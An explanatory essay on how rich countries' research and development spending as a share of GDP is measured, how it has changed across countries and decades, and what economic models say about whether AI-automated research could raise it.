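# Could automated research break the historical ceiling on research spending?

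## What counts as research spending, and what would it mean to break its ceiling?

Research and development (R&D) is the organised work by which companies, universities and governments find out new things and turn them into products and methods. Every rich country spends a lot on it, but that spending is a small part of national income. Across the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, it was 2.7 percent of output in 2024 and had been at that level since 2020 (OECD, 2026). Most economists who try to measure the benefits of R&D put them at several times the cost. The small share is therefore puzzling, and it can look like a ceiling.

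"Ceiling" may be too strong a word. Israel spends 6.8 percent of its output on R&D and South Korea 5.1 percent, so no fixed limit keeps other countries lower. But AI systems now do some research tasks that only people could do before, which raises the question of whether they could lift spending well above its usual range, or increase the amount of research without increasing spending. The answer depends first on what counts as research spending.

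### What statisticians count

Nearly all official figures on research spending use the definition in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide for national statisticians. It defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of it. To count, a project must pass five tests. It must aim at findings that are new, at least to the firm and its industry. It must rest on original ideas, which rules out routine adjustments. Its exact outcome and cost must be uncertain at the start. It must be planned and budgeted for, and its results must take a form that others could reproduce.

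Under these tests, a routine autopsy is medical care, but a study of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is R&D. Taking a rival's product apart to copy it is not R&D. The OECD also excludes market research, patent applications and tooling up a factory, though an invention may never reach buyers without them. Software is hard to classify, and an OECD working party drafted a separate annex on it, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025).

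Statisticians divide R&D into basic research, applied research and experimental development. Basic research seeks knowledge of how things work without a particular use in mind. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes, and adds to knowledge in doing so. For example, physicists who model how a crystal absorbs radiation are doing basic research. If they vary the temperature and the impurities to find the properties that a good radiation detector needs, they are doing applied research. Engineers who then test a new detector made from the crystal are doing experimental development.

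Most of a country's research spending goes to development, which is mostly done by engineers, though the word "research" may suggest physicists. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US agency that surveys research spending, estimates that Americans spent $993 billion on R&D in 2024. Of this, $668 billion went to experimental development, $180 billion to applied research and $145 billion to basic research (*U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, 2026).

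The OECD's Frascati definition of R&D treats human input as inherent to creativity and requires that a researcher contribute to every project. Read literally, it would exclude a laboratory with no researchers from the statistics, however much the laboratory discovered. As long as a researcher takes part, the computing a project uses is a cost of R&D like any other.

### Who pays, who performs, and the ratio to GDP

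Statisticians record both who performs research and who pays for it, because these are often different organisations. American businesses performed 77 percent of the country's R&D in 2024 and paid for 75 percent, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Universities performed 11 percent and paid for 3 percent. The federal government paid for 19 percent but performed only 8 percent, because much of its money goes to universities and other outside laboratories. It is also the largest funder of basic research, paying for 40 percent of it, while businesses perform 91 percent of experimental development.

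Research intensity is total spending on R&D in a year divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in that year. The numerator covers all research performed inside the country, whoever pays for it, and leaves out research that domestic firms finance abroad, as Our World in Data explains. For the United States in 2024 the numerator is $993.4 billion. The denominator is $29,298 billion, the figure in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts. So:

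993.4 ÷ 29,298 = 0.0339, or about 3.4 percent.

NCSES estimates that businesses fund 2.54 points of that and the federal government funds 0.63, so any ceiling in the United States depends largely on what companies choose to spend. The ratio was 2.67 percent in 2012, according to NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D*.

The second decimal place of this ratio is not very reliable. The National Science Board also reports a 2024 total of $1,009 billion, adjusted to be comparable with other countries' figures, and the research series in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* tables, which follows national accounts conventions, stands at $1,029 billion. As shares of the same GDP, these are 3.4 and 3.5 percent. The $993 billion figure is based largely on what companies expected to spend. In the 2023 survey, some companies also stopped reporting costs that did not meet the definition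 of R&D, which lowered the total and makes 2023 and 2024 hard to compare with earlier years. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) also scheduled revisions to GDP from 2021 onwards for the end of September 2026, and a revision of one percent would shift the ratio by about 0.03 percentage points.

A larger gap is in equipment, because the US total leaves out companies' capital spending on R&D, according to the technical notes to NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026). The total includes what a company pays to rent computing power for its experiments, which is a running cost, but not the purchase price if it buys the same chips. Because AI research uses a great deal of computing, the headline ratio could miss a good part of what companies spend on it.

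### Who gains from research

Suppose a bakery spends $10,000 working out how to keep its bread fresh for two more days. The discovery earns it an extra $2,000 a year. Customers who throw away less bread and rival bakeries that pick up the method gain another $6,000 a year between them.

Appropriability is the share of an innovation's total value that whoever paid for the research can keep. Here it is $2,000 out of $8,000, or 25 percent. The other $6,000 is a spillover, meaning value that goes to people or firms who did not pay for the research. Spillovers can also reach other inventors, as when a rival baker improves on the method. According to the National Science Board, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has estimated since 1988 how much research spillovers add to productivity.

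The private return on research is the yearly gain per dollar to whoever paid for it, and the social return is the yearly gain per dollar to everyone, including the payer. The bakery's private return is 20 percent a year, and its social return is 80 percent. If the owner could earn 25 percent by opening a second shop, it would make sense for her to do that instead, and the town would lose the better bread. Economists' usual argument that markets underspend on research applies the same reasoning on a larger scale, and its strength depends on how large spillovers are.

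A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is hard to exclude people who have not paid, so whoever pays for it has hardly anything to sell. A street lamp is the standard example, because it lights the pavement equally well for every passer-by, including the neighbour who refused to contribute. Published research is close to a public good. Scientists usually publish basic research and seldom sell it, while a firm can protect the results of applied work with patents or secrecy. Many people can use a patented drug formula without using it up, but the owner can exclude them from it, at least for some years, and so can charge.

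### Research on AI, and research by AI

Automated research labour means research tasks that AI systems, running on purchased computing power, do in place of paid people. A company that wants to know which of fifty ways of training a model works best could pay an engineer to write and run the tests, or pay for computing in a data centre where an AI system writes and runs them. Either way, the company is buying research.

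AI is also a subject of research, which can be classified by its purpose. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, including harm their makers did not intend. Clear examples are a method that halves the cost of training a model, which is capabilities research, and a test of whether a model will deceive its users, which is safety research.

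Much AI research serves both safety and capabilities. A model that follows instructions more faithfully is less likely to do damage and is also a better product. A technique for finding out why a model makes mistakes can expose a dangerous habit and can also help engineers raise the model's scores. Two careful people could therefore sort the same projects and report quite different amounts of safety spending. Official statistics don't settle the question, because the National Science Board reports the $65 billion that American businesses spent on AI R&D in 2023 as a single sum.

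### Three ways to break the ceiling

People who say that AI could break the ceiling on research may mean that research would take a higher share of GDP, such as 5 or 10 percent in a country that now spends 3. They may mean that research would use a higher share of the economy's real resources, such as its workers or computing power. Or they may mean that the same money would buy more research. These outcomes don't always occur together, as a small made-up economy shows.

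Suppose a country has a national income of $1,000 billion and a workforce of ten million. It spends $30 billion on 10,000 research projects, which typically take ten researchers and cost $3 million each. Now suppose AI systems take over half of the researchers' work at a negligible computing cost, so that a project needs five researchers and $1.5 million. The result depends on how companies and governments respond. The last row leaves AI out and makes researchers more expensive instead.

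| Case | Spending | Projects | Share of income | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 billion | 10,000 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Cost halves, budgets stay the same | $30 billion | 20,000 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Cost halves, budgets fall by a fifth | $24 billion | 16,000 | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Cost halves, budgets rise by half | $45 billion | 30,000 | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| No AI, cost per project rises by a fifth | $36 billion | 10,000 | 3.6% | 1.0% |

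When the cost of research halves and budgets stay the same, the country does twice as much research, but its research intensity (research spending as a share of GDP) does not change. If budgets fall by a fifth, the country still does 60 percent more research than before, even though its research intensity falls. In the last row, research intensity rises to 3.6 percent, but the country does no extra research.

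In practice, computing would not be free, so some of the money would move from salaries to computing bills. Research would then use fewer of the country's workers and more of its computing power, possibly while still taking 3 percent of income. Income may change as well. If cheap research helped the economy double in size while research budgets rose by half, the ratio would fall to 2.25 percent during a research boom.

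Official statistics would not easily show a fall in the cost of research. To compare years, NCSES adjusts R&D spending with the price index for GDP as a whole, which turns the $993 billion of 2024 into $792 billion at 2017 prices. The result measures how much the money could have bought across the whole economy. If the cost of an experiment fell by half while other prices held steady, the adjusted figure would not reflect it. The national accounts use a separate price series for research, but it doesn't measure the number of experiments or discoveries either. Comparing the $1,029 billion above with the $862 billion at 2017 prices in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* tables implies that research prices rose about 19 percent between 2017 and 2024, while prices in general rose about 25 percent.

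International comparisons have the same problem. In 2024, China's R&D spending was about half of US spending at market exchange rates, but about 102 percent of it after the OECD adjusted for what a yuan buys in China. Even that adjustment uses the prices of goods in general, because nobody compiles such price comparisons for research itself.

More research doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Research productivity, the rate of technical progress per unit of research effort, can fall as effort grows, for instance if the extra projects address smaller questions or repeat one another. If productivity fell by half while the number of projects doubled, the country in the table would do twice the research and advance no faster than before.

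## Has the share of income spent on research really been stable?

The idea of a ceiling depends on the claim that rich countries have spent about the same share of their income on research for decades. American figures go back to 1953, and whether they support that claim depends on the years chosen.

Americans spent 1.33 percent of GDP on R&D in 1953 and 2.79 percent in 1964, during the space race. The share then fell almost every year until 1978, when it reached 2.07 percent. It recovered to 2.64 percent in 1985, slid to 2.32 percent in 1994 and did not pass its 1964 level until 2017, according to NCSES's *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D, and ratio of R&D*. After that it climbed quickly, to 3.09 percent in 2019 and a record 3.43 percent in 2022. In 2024 it was 3.39 percent.

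Whether the share looks stable depends on the years compared. It was about the same in 2016, at 2.77 percent, as in 1964, but it rose by two-thirds between 1978 and 2022. Conor Gowder of SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy, calculates that the share rose by 110 percent between 1953 and 1964 and by only 22 percent in the next sixty years.

American research spending grew about four and a half times after inflation between 1964 and 2016, but its share of GDP ended where it began because the economy grew just as much. The share can also rise when spending falls. In 2009 spending fell from $404.8 billion to $402.9 billion, but the recession cut GDP by a larger percentage, so the share rose from 2.74 to 2.78 percent.

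### The payers changed places

Total US research spending combines money from sources whose shares have moved in opposite directions. The table gives this spending as a percentage of GDP.

| Year | Total | Paid by federal government | Paid by business | Paid by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1.33 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 1964 | 2.79 | 1.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 1978 | 2.07 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
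| 1987 | 2.60 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.11 |
| 2000 | 2.61 | 0.66 | 1.81 | 0.14 |
| 2022 | 3.43 | 0.63 | 2.59 | 0.21 |
| 2024 | 3.39 | 0.63 | 2.54 | 0.22 |

In 1964 the federal government paid for two-thirds of American research. Companies did most of the research, but largely with government money. They performed research worth 1.91 percent of GDP and paid for only 0.86 percent. Business funding overtook federal funding in 1980. By 2023 companies paid for nearly as much research as they performed, 2.56 percent of GDP compared with 2.65 percent.

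Research took almost the same share of income in 2000 as in 1987 because companies made up for a near halving of federal funding. This was probably in good part a coincidence, since business funding did not closely offset federal cuts in other periods. Between 1964 and 1978, federal funding fell by 0.82 percentage points and business funding rose by only 0.09, so the total dropped. Between 2012 and 2024, business funding rose by 0.84 points, far more than was needed to replace the 0.13-point fall in federal funding.

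Most of the recent rise in American R&D as a share of GDP came from experimental development, the product development that companies pay for. It grew from 1.67 percent of GDP in 2010 to 2.31 percent in 2022, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D-to-GDP Ratio Reached 3.43% in 2022, Driven by Experimental Development*. That accounts for 0.64 points of the total rise of 0.73. Basic research stayed at about 0.5 percent of GDP throughout.

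Other rich countries have moved in the same direction, though less far. The OECD reports that businesses performed 73 percent of research in its member countries in 2024, up from 67 percent in 2010.

### Flat averages and fast climbers

Research took about 2.25 percent of GDP across the OECD in 2005, according to *Global trends in R&D Spending* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2007). The share rose by about a fifth to 2.7 percent in 2020 and stayed there through 2024.

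Individual countries' shares have changed much more than the average, in both directions. The 2005 figures for Israel, Sweden, Finland and China in the next table come from *R&D in Knowledge-Intensive Economies*, an overview of international data from about 2008.

| Economy | Share of GDP in 2005 | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 4.7% | 6.8% (2024) |
| Sweden | 3.9% | 3.6% (2024) |
| Finland | 3.5% | 3.2% (2024) |
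| United States | 2.5% | 3.4% (2024) |
| OECD area | 2.25% | 2.7% (2024) |
| China | 1.3% | 2.8% (2025) |

The European Union is the best example of a share that has barely risen despite efforts to raise it. In 2002 its leaders set a target of 3 percent of GDP by 2010. The share in 2024 was 2.1 percent according to the OECD, and 2.2 percent according to Eurostat's *EU spending on R&D exceeded €403 billion in 2024* (2025). Spending in euros grew by 62 percent from 2014 to 2024, but GDP in euros grew nearly as fast, so the share rose by only 0.1 percentage points. The target date is now 2030, and a European Commission report estimates that meeting it would take about €560 billion in extra investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces €560b R&D shortfall as innovation bottlenecks stifle growth* (2026).

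Sweden, Belgium, Austria, Finland, Germany and Denmark nevertheless spent at least 3 percent of GDP on research in 2024. Belgium was already rich when its share rose from about 2.4 to 3.4 percent in a decade. Romania and Malta spent 0.5 percent each. The EU average hardly moved because the countries that gained most, such as Belgium, Greece, Estonia and Croatia, have small economies.

China more than doubled the share of GDP it spends on R&D in twenty years. In 2025 it spent 3.93 trillion yuan, or 2.8 percent of GDP, exceeding the OECD average of 2.72 percent for the first time, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). The OECD average is from before 2025, so the comparison slightly favours China. The share varies as widely within China as it does between countries. Beijing spent 7.10 percent of its local output on research and Shanghai 4.55 percent, according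 to a commentary by the government statistician Luo Qiushi in 刘 (2026), *2025年全国共投入研究与试验发展经费突破3.9万亿 保持稳定增长趋势*.

South Korea, at 5.1 percent, and Israel, at 6.8 percent, are the clearest exceptions to any supposed limit. Israel already led the world in 2005, and its share has since risen by more percentage points than China's. Israel is a slightly weaker exception because the ratio divides research done in a place by that place's output, but the results can sell worldwide. A small economy that hosts laboratories for a much larger market can therefore have a very high ratio. The same reasoning applies to Beijing. This explanation fits South Korea less well, because it has some fifty million people and a broad industrial economy.

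Few national totals for 2025 are out, and the OECD plans to publish its first official set on 31 March 2027. The available figures suggest modest changes. The EU spent €422 billion, about 5 percent more than in 2024 (CEO Magazyn Polska, *Wydatki na B+R w UE sięgnęły 422 mld euro. Polska poniżej średniej*, 2026). Romania's spending stayed at 0.52 percent of GDP (ACTMedia, *Romania spends 0.52% of GDP on research and development in 2025*, 2026).

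The only US figure available so far is the research line in the national accounts, which follows different rules from the NCSES total. In FRED's tables, it rose from $1,029 billion to $1,081 billion, a gain of 5 percent before inflation but only 1.4 percent after it. This was slower than in any of the previous three years. The slowdown is surprising because the largest companies' research budgets grew faster in 2025 and faster still in early 2026, according to *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (Gibson 2026).

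### Why countries differ

Much of the difference comes from what a country makes. In the United States in 2005, six industries accounted for more than three-quarters of industrial research: computers and electronics, chemicals, aerospace and defence, cars, computer services and research services. Together they spent 7.7 percent of their sales on R&D, compared with 1.3 percent in all other industries, according to *R&D in Knowledge-Intensive Economies*.

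Those two rates show how strong the effect can be. Suppose research-heavy industries make a fifth of all sales in one country and a tenth in another. If every firm spends the same share of its sales on research as its American counterpart, research takes 2.6 percent of sales in the first country and 1.9 percent in the second. The second country spends less only because it has fewer chip makers and drug companies. *Global trends in R&D Spending* attributes Europe's lower share mainly to differences of this kind, such as the small size of its information technology sector.

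Industry mix can also make a country's share depend on one or two firms. Makers of communications equipment did almost half of Finland's business research in 2004. In Germany the car industry did 32 percent.

Industry mix is only a partial explanation, because something must explain why research-heavy industries grow in some countries and not in others. In *R&D and Development* (2003), Daniel Lederman and William Maloney, then economists at the World Bank, used data from many countries over several decades to look for deeper causes. They found that the share of GDP spent on research rises as countries grow richer, and rises faster at higher incomes. The factors that best accounted for this pattern were deeper credit markets, stronger protection of patents and other intellectual property, governments better able to raise and direct money, and better research institutions.

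Each of these has a plausible mechanism. Research may pay off years later or never, and a failed experiment leaves lenders nothing to repossess, so firms in countries with shallow credit markets will tend to do less of it. Patents let a firm keep more of the value of its research. Public money pays for university research that companies rarely fund. But rich countries usually have all four at once, so it is hard to tell from such comparisons how much each contributes. It is also hard to rule out that research caused some of the wealth.

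### How far to trust the figures

Small changes in the ratio can come from changes in how research spending is counted. Some American companies adopted stricter reporting in the 2023 survey, and NCSES says it will not revise the figures for 2022 and earlier to match. It calls the effect on the total a "meaningful decrease" but does not give its size. The fall from 3.43 percent in 2022 to 3.39 percent in 2024 may therefore reflect the new reporting, and on a consistent basis the share might well have kept rising.

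Software is a larger uncertainty. American businesses spent $302 billion on software R&D in 2023, according to the National Science Board, which is about a third of all US R&D that year. Writing a new kind of database counts as R&D and fixing bugs in an old one does not, but the same team may do both in the same week. If companies had wrongly counted a tenth of the $302 billion as R&D, the share of US income spent on R&D would be overstated by about 0.1 percentage points. Mislabelling could have inflated the US rise since 2012, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because companies would have to have mislabelled more than two-thirds of the $302 billion.

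Changes in coverage have mostly had small effects. When NCSES began counting companies with fewer than five employees in 2016, the change added $4.8 billion, less than 0.03 percent of GDP. A bigger discrepancy appeared in 2009, when federal agencies reported committing $141 billion to R&D and the organisations doing the work reported $127 billion of federal money, a gap of about 0.1 percent of GDP.

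Statisticians also revise old figures. In 2007 the published US share for 2005 was 2.62 percent, but NCSES now gives 2.49 percent, so it warns readers to take trends only from its latest edition. The OECD comparison above has this problem because it sets an old figure for 2005, 2.25 percent, against a new one, 2.7 percent. If later revisions lowered the OECD's 2005 share as they did the American one, the true rise was somewhat larger than it appears. The OECD's membership has also changed since 2005, when it had 30 members and did not include Israel.

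None of these problems is large enough to account for the rise in the share of income that Israel or China spends on research, but they are about as large as most of the year-to-year changes that make the news.

### Research workers as a share of all workers

The share of an economy that goes into research can be measured in people as well as money. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), the economist Charles Jones counted the scientists and engineers doing R&D in five rich countries, including the United States, and found that their share of the workforce had risen for decades. He estimated that about 80 percent of the growth in American output per worker between 1950 and 1993 came from this rise and from longer schooling.

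A growing share of researchers may seem to conflict with a fairly steady share of spending. The two fit together through a simple identity:

Share of income spent on research = share of workers in research × (spending per researcher ÷ output per worker)

The made-up economy in the previous section had 1 percent of its workers in research and spent $300,000 a year on each of them, three times its output per worker of $100,000, so research took 3 percent of income. If the share of workers in research rose by half, to 1.5 percent, while spending on each researcher fell to twice the output per worker, research would still take 3 percent of income.

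Jones's main point is that the share of workers in research cannot rise for ever, because it can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose the workforce grows by 1 percent a year and the share in research by 2 percent, so the number of researchers grows by about 3 percent. If the share started at 1 percent, it would reach 100 percent in about 230 years. It would have to level off long before that, because some people have to grow food and look after the sick. The number of researchers would then grow only as fast as the workforce, at 1 percent a year.

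This matters for growth because, in Jones's account, new ideas become harder to find, so steady progress needs a growing number of researchers. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), he estimates that population growth, the one source of growth that could continue indefinitely, contributed only about 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2 percent annual growth in American income per person. He lists AI systems that do research among the things that might offset the slowdown.

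Jones's limit follows from arithmetic, but it applies to people and is far from being reached. It doesn't explain why research spending should stop at 3 percent of income rather than 6.

### Are "stable" and "ceiling" the right words?

The share of income spent on research has been roughly stable in the OECD on average since 2020 and in the EU since 2014. It was also stable in the United States from the mid-1980s to 2012, if a range of 2.3 to 2.8 percent counts as stable. It was not stable in the United States before or after that period, and it has not been stable in China, Israel or Belgium.

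Most rich economies spend between 2 and 3.5 percent of income on research, but Korea and Israel spend far more, and no country's figures show a ceiling at which increases stop. The countries that raised their share substantially did so slowly. Belgium gained 1.0 percentage point in ten years, Israel about 2.1 in nineteen, China 1.5 in twenty and the United States 0.8 in the decade to 2022. Even in the American surge of 1953 to 1964, driven largely by federal money, the share rose only 0.13 points a year.

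When the share of income spent on research has risen fast, it has risen by about a tenth of a percentage point a year. At that pace, the United States would take about seventeen years to get from 3.4 percent to Korea's level. For automated research labour to break with past spending, the share would have to rise much faster than that for several years.

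## What decides how much of its income an economy spends on research?

A country's research intensity, the share of its income spent on research, results from separate decisions by thousands of companies, universities and government departments. Economists' standard explanation for the total is that companies expand their research until doing more would be unprofitable, so the profits from ideas determine how much research an economy does.

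### How profits set the research share

Most models of this kind build on one that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990. The textbook chapter *The Engine of Growth* compares research in Romer's model to gold mining in the Wild West, because anyone can prospect for ideas and sell what they find. An idea in the model is the design of a new product, such as a faster computer chip. The inventor patents the design and sells the patent to a manufacturer, who can then charge more for the product than it costs to make.

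Four numbers determine the share of GDP an economy spends on research: the fraction b of GDP that ideas earn as profits, the growth rate g of the stock of ideas, the growth rate y of GDP, and the interest rate r that investors can earn on other assets.

If GDP is Y, there are A ideas, and a constant share b of GDP goes to profits on ideas, then each idea earns bY ÷ A a year. Profit per idea therefore changes at the rate y − g, where y and g are the growth rates of GDP and the number of ideas.

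Next comes the price of an idea. A buyer could put the same money into other assets and earn r, so the price settles where the patent also returns r. The patent's return has two parts: the year's profit, and any rise in the price of the patent itself. In a steadily growing economy the price rises as fast as the profit does, at y − g. So profit divided by price, plus y − g, equals r, which gives:

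price of an idea = (bY ÷ A) ÷ (r − y + g)

The last step is free entry. If finding an idea cost less than its price, prospectors would make easy money and more people would take up research until the easy money was gone. If it cost more, some would give up. Research spending therefore equals the number of new ideas in a year, gA, multiplied by the price of each. Dividing by GDP removes both A and Y:

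research share = b × g ÷ (r − y + g)

Suppose ideas earn 10 percent of GDP, the stock of ideas grows by 2 percent a year, and the interest rate is 4 points above the growth rate of GDP. The share of GDP spent on research is then 0.10 × 0.02 ÷ (0.04 + 0.02), or 3.3 percent.

In dollars, the same example has a GDP of $1,000 billion, an interest rate of 7 percent and GDP growth of 3 percent. The 10,000 existing ideas earn a total of $100 billion a year, or $10 million each, and the profit on each grows by 1 percent a year. An idea is therefore worth $10 million ÷ (0.07 − 0.01), or about $167 million. Inventors find 200 new ideas in the year, worth about $33 billion in total, so they spend that much on research.

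### The ceiling in the model

In this example, companies spend only a third of the profits from ideas on finding new ones. Those profits come from every idea found so far, but companies spend only as much on research each year as that year's discoveries are worth. The rest of the profit is the return to people who paid for earlier research.

The research share cannot exceed b, because the fraction g ÷ (r − y + g) is below one whenever the interest rate is higher than the growth rate of GDP. The model requires that condition anyway, because otherwise an asset whose income grew in line with GDP would be worth an unlimited amount. In theory, then, privately funded research is limited by the profit that ideas earn, not by any particular figure such as 3 percent.

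| Case | b | g | r − y | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 2% | 4% | 3.3% |
| Ideas earn twice as much | 20% | 2% | 4% | 6.7% |
| Ideas grow twice as fast | 10% | 4% | 4% | 5.0% |
| Ideas grow ten times as fast | 10% | 20% | 4% | 8.3% |
| Investors demand a higher return | 10% | 2% | 8% | 2.0% |

Doubling the profits doubles the share of income spent on research. Doubling the growth of ideas raises that share only by half, because when new ideas arrive faster, each existing idea loses its part of the profits sooner and is worth less from the start.

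The formula does not include the cost of finding an idea, so cheaper research changes the research share only if the growth of ideas, their profits or the interest rate also changes.

The simplest versions of the model also assume patents last forever. If each idea in the example earned its profit for only twenty years, it would be worth about $117 million instead of $167 million, and research spending would be 2.3 percent of GDP.

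### How large are the profits?

The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of b, and economists have no direct measure of the profits from ideas. Comin (2003), in *R&D*, estimated them from typical prices. If makers of new capital goods charge 20 percent more than their costs, a sixth of their sales is profit. If those goods account for a third of GDP, profits from ideas are about 5.6 percent of GDP.

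In the textbook version, by contrast, the same one-third share for capital implies that manufacturers charge three times their costs, so income from ideas is 22 percent of GDP. With the growth and interest rates of the worked example, research would take 7.4 percent of GDP, about three times the share that American companies fund. A plausible theory can therefore produce almost any share between 2 and 7 percent, depending on how much pricing power inventors have.

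Israel's research share is higher than Comin's figure for profits. This does not contradict the model, because Israeli research can also earn profits abroad, while the formula compares profits with only one country's GDP.

Comin used the formula in reverse, solving for the growth of ideas from a US research share of about 2 percent, an interest rate of 7 percent and GDP growth of 3.4 percent. The result was about 2 percent a year. He estimated that this accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of the 2.2 percent yearly growth in productivity, with an upper limit of 0.3 to 0.5 points. He reasoned that low spending implies ideas are worth little, since companies would otherwise spend more. He therefore suggested that the United States may already do about the right amount of research, although most studies that measure the returns directly find much larger benefits.

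His conclusion depends on free entry. If companies are short of cash, or set research budgets by habit, they may spend little on research even when it is worth a lot. So it matters whether profits actually determine the share of income spent on research.

### What sets the growth of ideas

Economists disagree about what determines g. In Romer's model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling a country's researchers would permanently double its rate of progress. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this does not fit the history of industrialised countries. The number of researchers has risen for decades, as Jones's later count in five rich countries confirmed, but growth has not sped up to match.

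Jones changed the model so that past discoveries help new research less than Romer had assumed. In his version, the long-run growth of ideas depends on how fast the population, and so the number of researchers, grows. If a government subsidy raised the research share from 3 to 4 percent, the stock of ideas would grow faster for a while, then slow to its old rate. The country would end up richer than without the subsidy but growing no faster.

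The formula is easier to use in Jones's version, where the research share has no long-run effect on g, so g, b and the interest and growth rates determine the share. In Romer's version, research and growth affect each other, so one has to solve for both at once.

It also means that we cannot tell from growth figures how a country decides its research spending. In his chapter *Growth and Ideas*, Jones solves the same model under several arrangements. Long-run growth is the same whether the economy puts a fixed fraction of its skilled workers into research, regardless of profit, or companies do research for profit.

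### Do companies just spend a fixed fraction of sales?

In the standard model, anyone with a worthwhile idea can pay for the research, and the government plays no part. Neither assumption is true of real economies, and companies may not weigh each project in the way the model requires.

One alternative is that companies set research budgets as a percentage of sales and rarely change the percentage. Data on their budgets are consistent with this. In *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*, Clancy and Dyèvre compared listed companies that do research within the same narrow industry and year. A company with 10 percent more sales typically spent 10 percent more on research. Economists first noticed this pattern in the 1960s, and a 1982 study of 2,600 manufacturers found it too.

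If habit explains the pattern, the national research share stays steady because companies keep their own research percentages steady. It would change mainly when research-heavy industries grew or shrank relative to the rest of the economy.

However, companies that maximised profits could produce the same pattern. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, attribute it to cost spreading. Suppose a $2 million project would save a tenth of a cent on every dollar of sales. A company with $5 billion in sales would save $5 million a year and recover the cost in five months. A company with $500 million in sales would save $0.5 million a year and need four years to recover it. The larger company therefore has good reason to do more research, including projects that a smaller one would turn down.

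Cost spreading also helps explain why larger companies get fewer inventions per research dollar, which might otherwise look like waste. Clancy and Dyèvre find this pattern in patents, new products in shops and innovations reported in the press. A company that can use each result across a huge volume of sales can profitably take on weaker projects.

*Innovating Firms and Aggregate Innovation* (Klette and Kortum, 2002) likewise models competing firms whose research spending stays much the same fraction of revenue over time, and that fraction has little to do with a firm's size. The steady percentage is real, but it is weak evidence that managers follow a rule of thumb.

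Differences between industries also count against a general habit. *Firm Size and R&D Intensity* combined data on the business units of American companies with survey answers about how much there was to discover in each industry and how well companies could protect their discoveries. Among units that did research, a unit's size had no effect on the share of sales it spent on research. Business-unit and company size together explained less than one percent of the variation in that share, while industry explained nearly half. The profit model implies roughly this, since b and g differ between making drugs and making furniture. But industry leaves about half the variation unexplained, and some of that could well be habit.

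Some companies do not base their research budgets on sales. A new biotechnology company may spend tens of millions of dollars on research before it has sold anything. Its investors are paying for profits they expect later, as the buyers of patents do in Romer's model.

### Do companies run short of money?

A failed research project leaves lenders nothing to repossess. Research projects are also hard for outsiders to judge, and an inventor who explains one fully may give the idea away. Some worthwhile research may therefore never find a backer.

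In the formula, this works like a higher interest rate. Suppose large companies can raise money at 7 percent but a small company's investors want 13 percent. The $10 million idea in the worked example is then worth $167 million to a large company and only $83 million to the small one. If finding it costs $120 million, the small company would lose money by pursuing it.

Hall and Lerner (2009) reviewed the evidence in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* and concluded that small and new innovative firms face a high cost of capital, a problem that venture capital only partly solves. For large firms they found the evidence mixed. Large firms do seem to prefer funding research from their own income, and Hall and Lerner report that they manage their cash flow to do so. That doesn't necessarily mean they are short of money, since they may be setting cash aside to protect their research from a bad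 year.

Shortage of money therefore explains why new firms do too little research more convincingly than it explains why a whole country spends 3 percent of GDP on research instead of 6, because established firms do most business research. Lenders may also be less reluctant than economists once thought. *Financing Innovation* (Kerr and Nanda, 2014) describes a growing body of work that finds a role for debt in paying for innovation.

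As a rough check, total American research spending fell by only half a percent in the 2009 recession, even though credit became scarce. That total includes government money, which may have hidden a larger fall in companies' research spending.

Even without an overall shortage, research money may be poorly distributed among companies. With free entry, an extra research dollar should earn about as much in one company as in another, because money would move to wherever it earned more. Lehr (2025), in *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?*, finds that the distribution of research across American companies has become less efficient, and that this contributed to the recent slowdown in productivity growth. Difficulty raising money is one possible cause, but other obstacles could have the same effect.

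### Public budgets

The profit model does not explain government research spending. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones considers an economy in which the government raises taxes, hires all the researchers and gives their discoveries away. Nobody profits from ideas there, so b and the ceiling on private research are both zero. The country could still spend 1 percent or 10 percent of its income on research, depending on what voters and politicians would accept.

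In practice, research competes with pensions, health care, defence and tax cuts, and its benefits often arrive after the politicians who funded it have left office. Nothing in the formula seems to explain why federal research funding has fallen by two-thirds as a share of American GDP since 1964, but the end of the space race is an obvious political cause.

A limit on public budgets matters less if companies make up the difference. Some American opponents of higher federal funding argue that public money mostly displaces private money. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) argues instead that companies do more research when they can build on publicly funded discoveries. ITIF is a think tank that wants more federal research, and its pamphlet is advocacy.

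The American record gives little support to the idea that public research funding fully displaces private funding. When federal funding shrank between 1964 and 1978, companies replaced only about 11 cents of each lost dollar. Other things changed in those years, so the figure is only suggestive. But if it is even roughly right, political decisions can greatly change total national research spending.

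This also means the formula's result should be compared with the research that companies pay for, which was 2.54 percent of American GDP in 2024, rather than with the total of 3.39 percent. With the baseline growth and interest rates, ideas would have to earn about 7.6 percent of GDP for the formula to give 2.54 percent.

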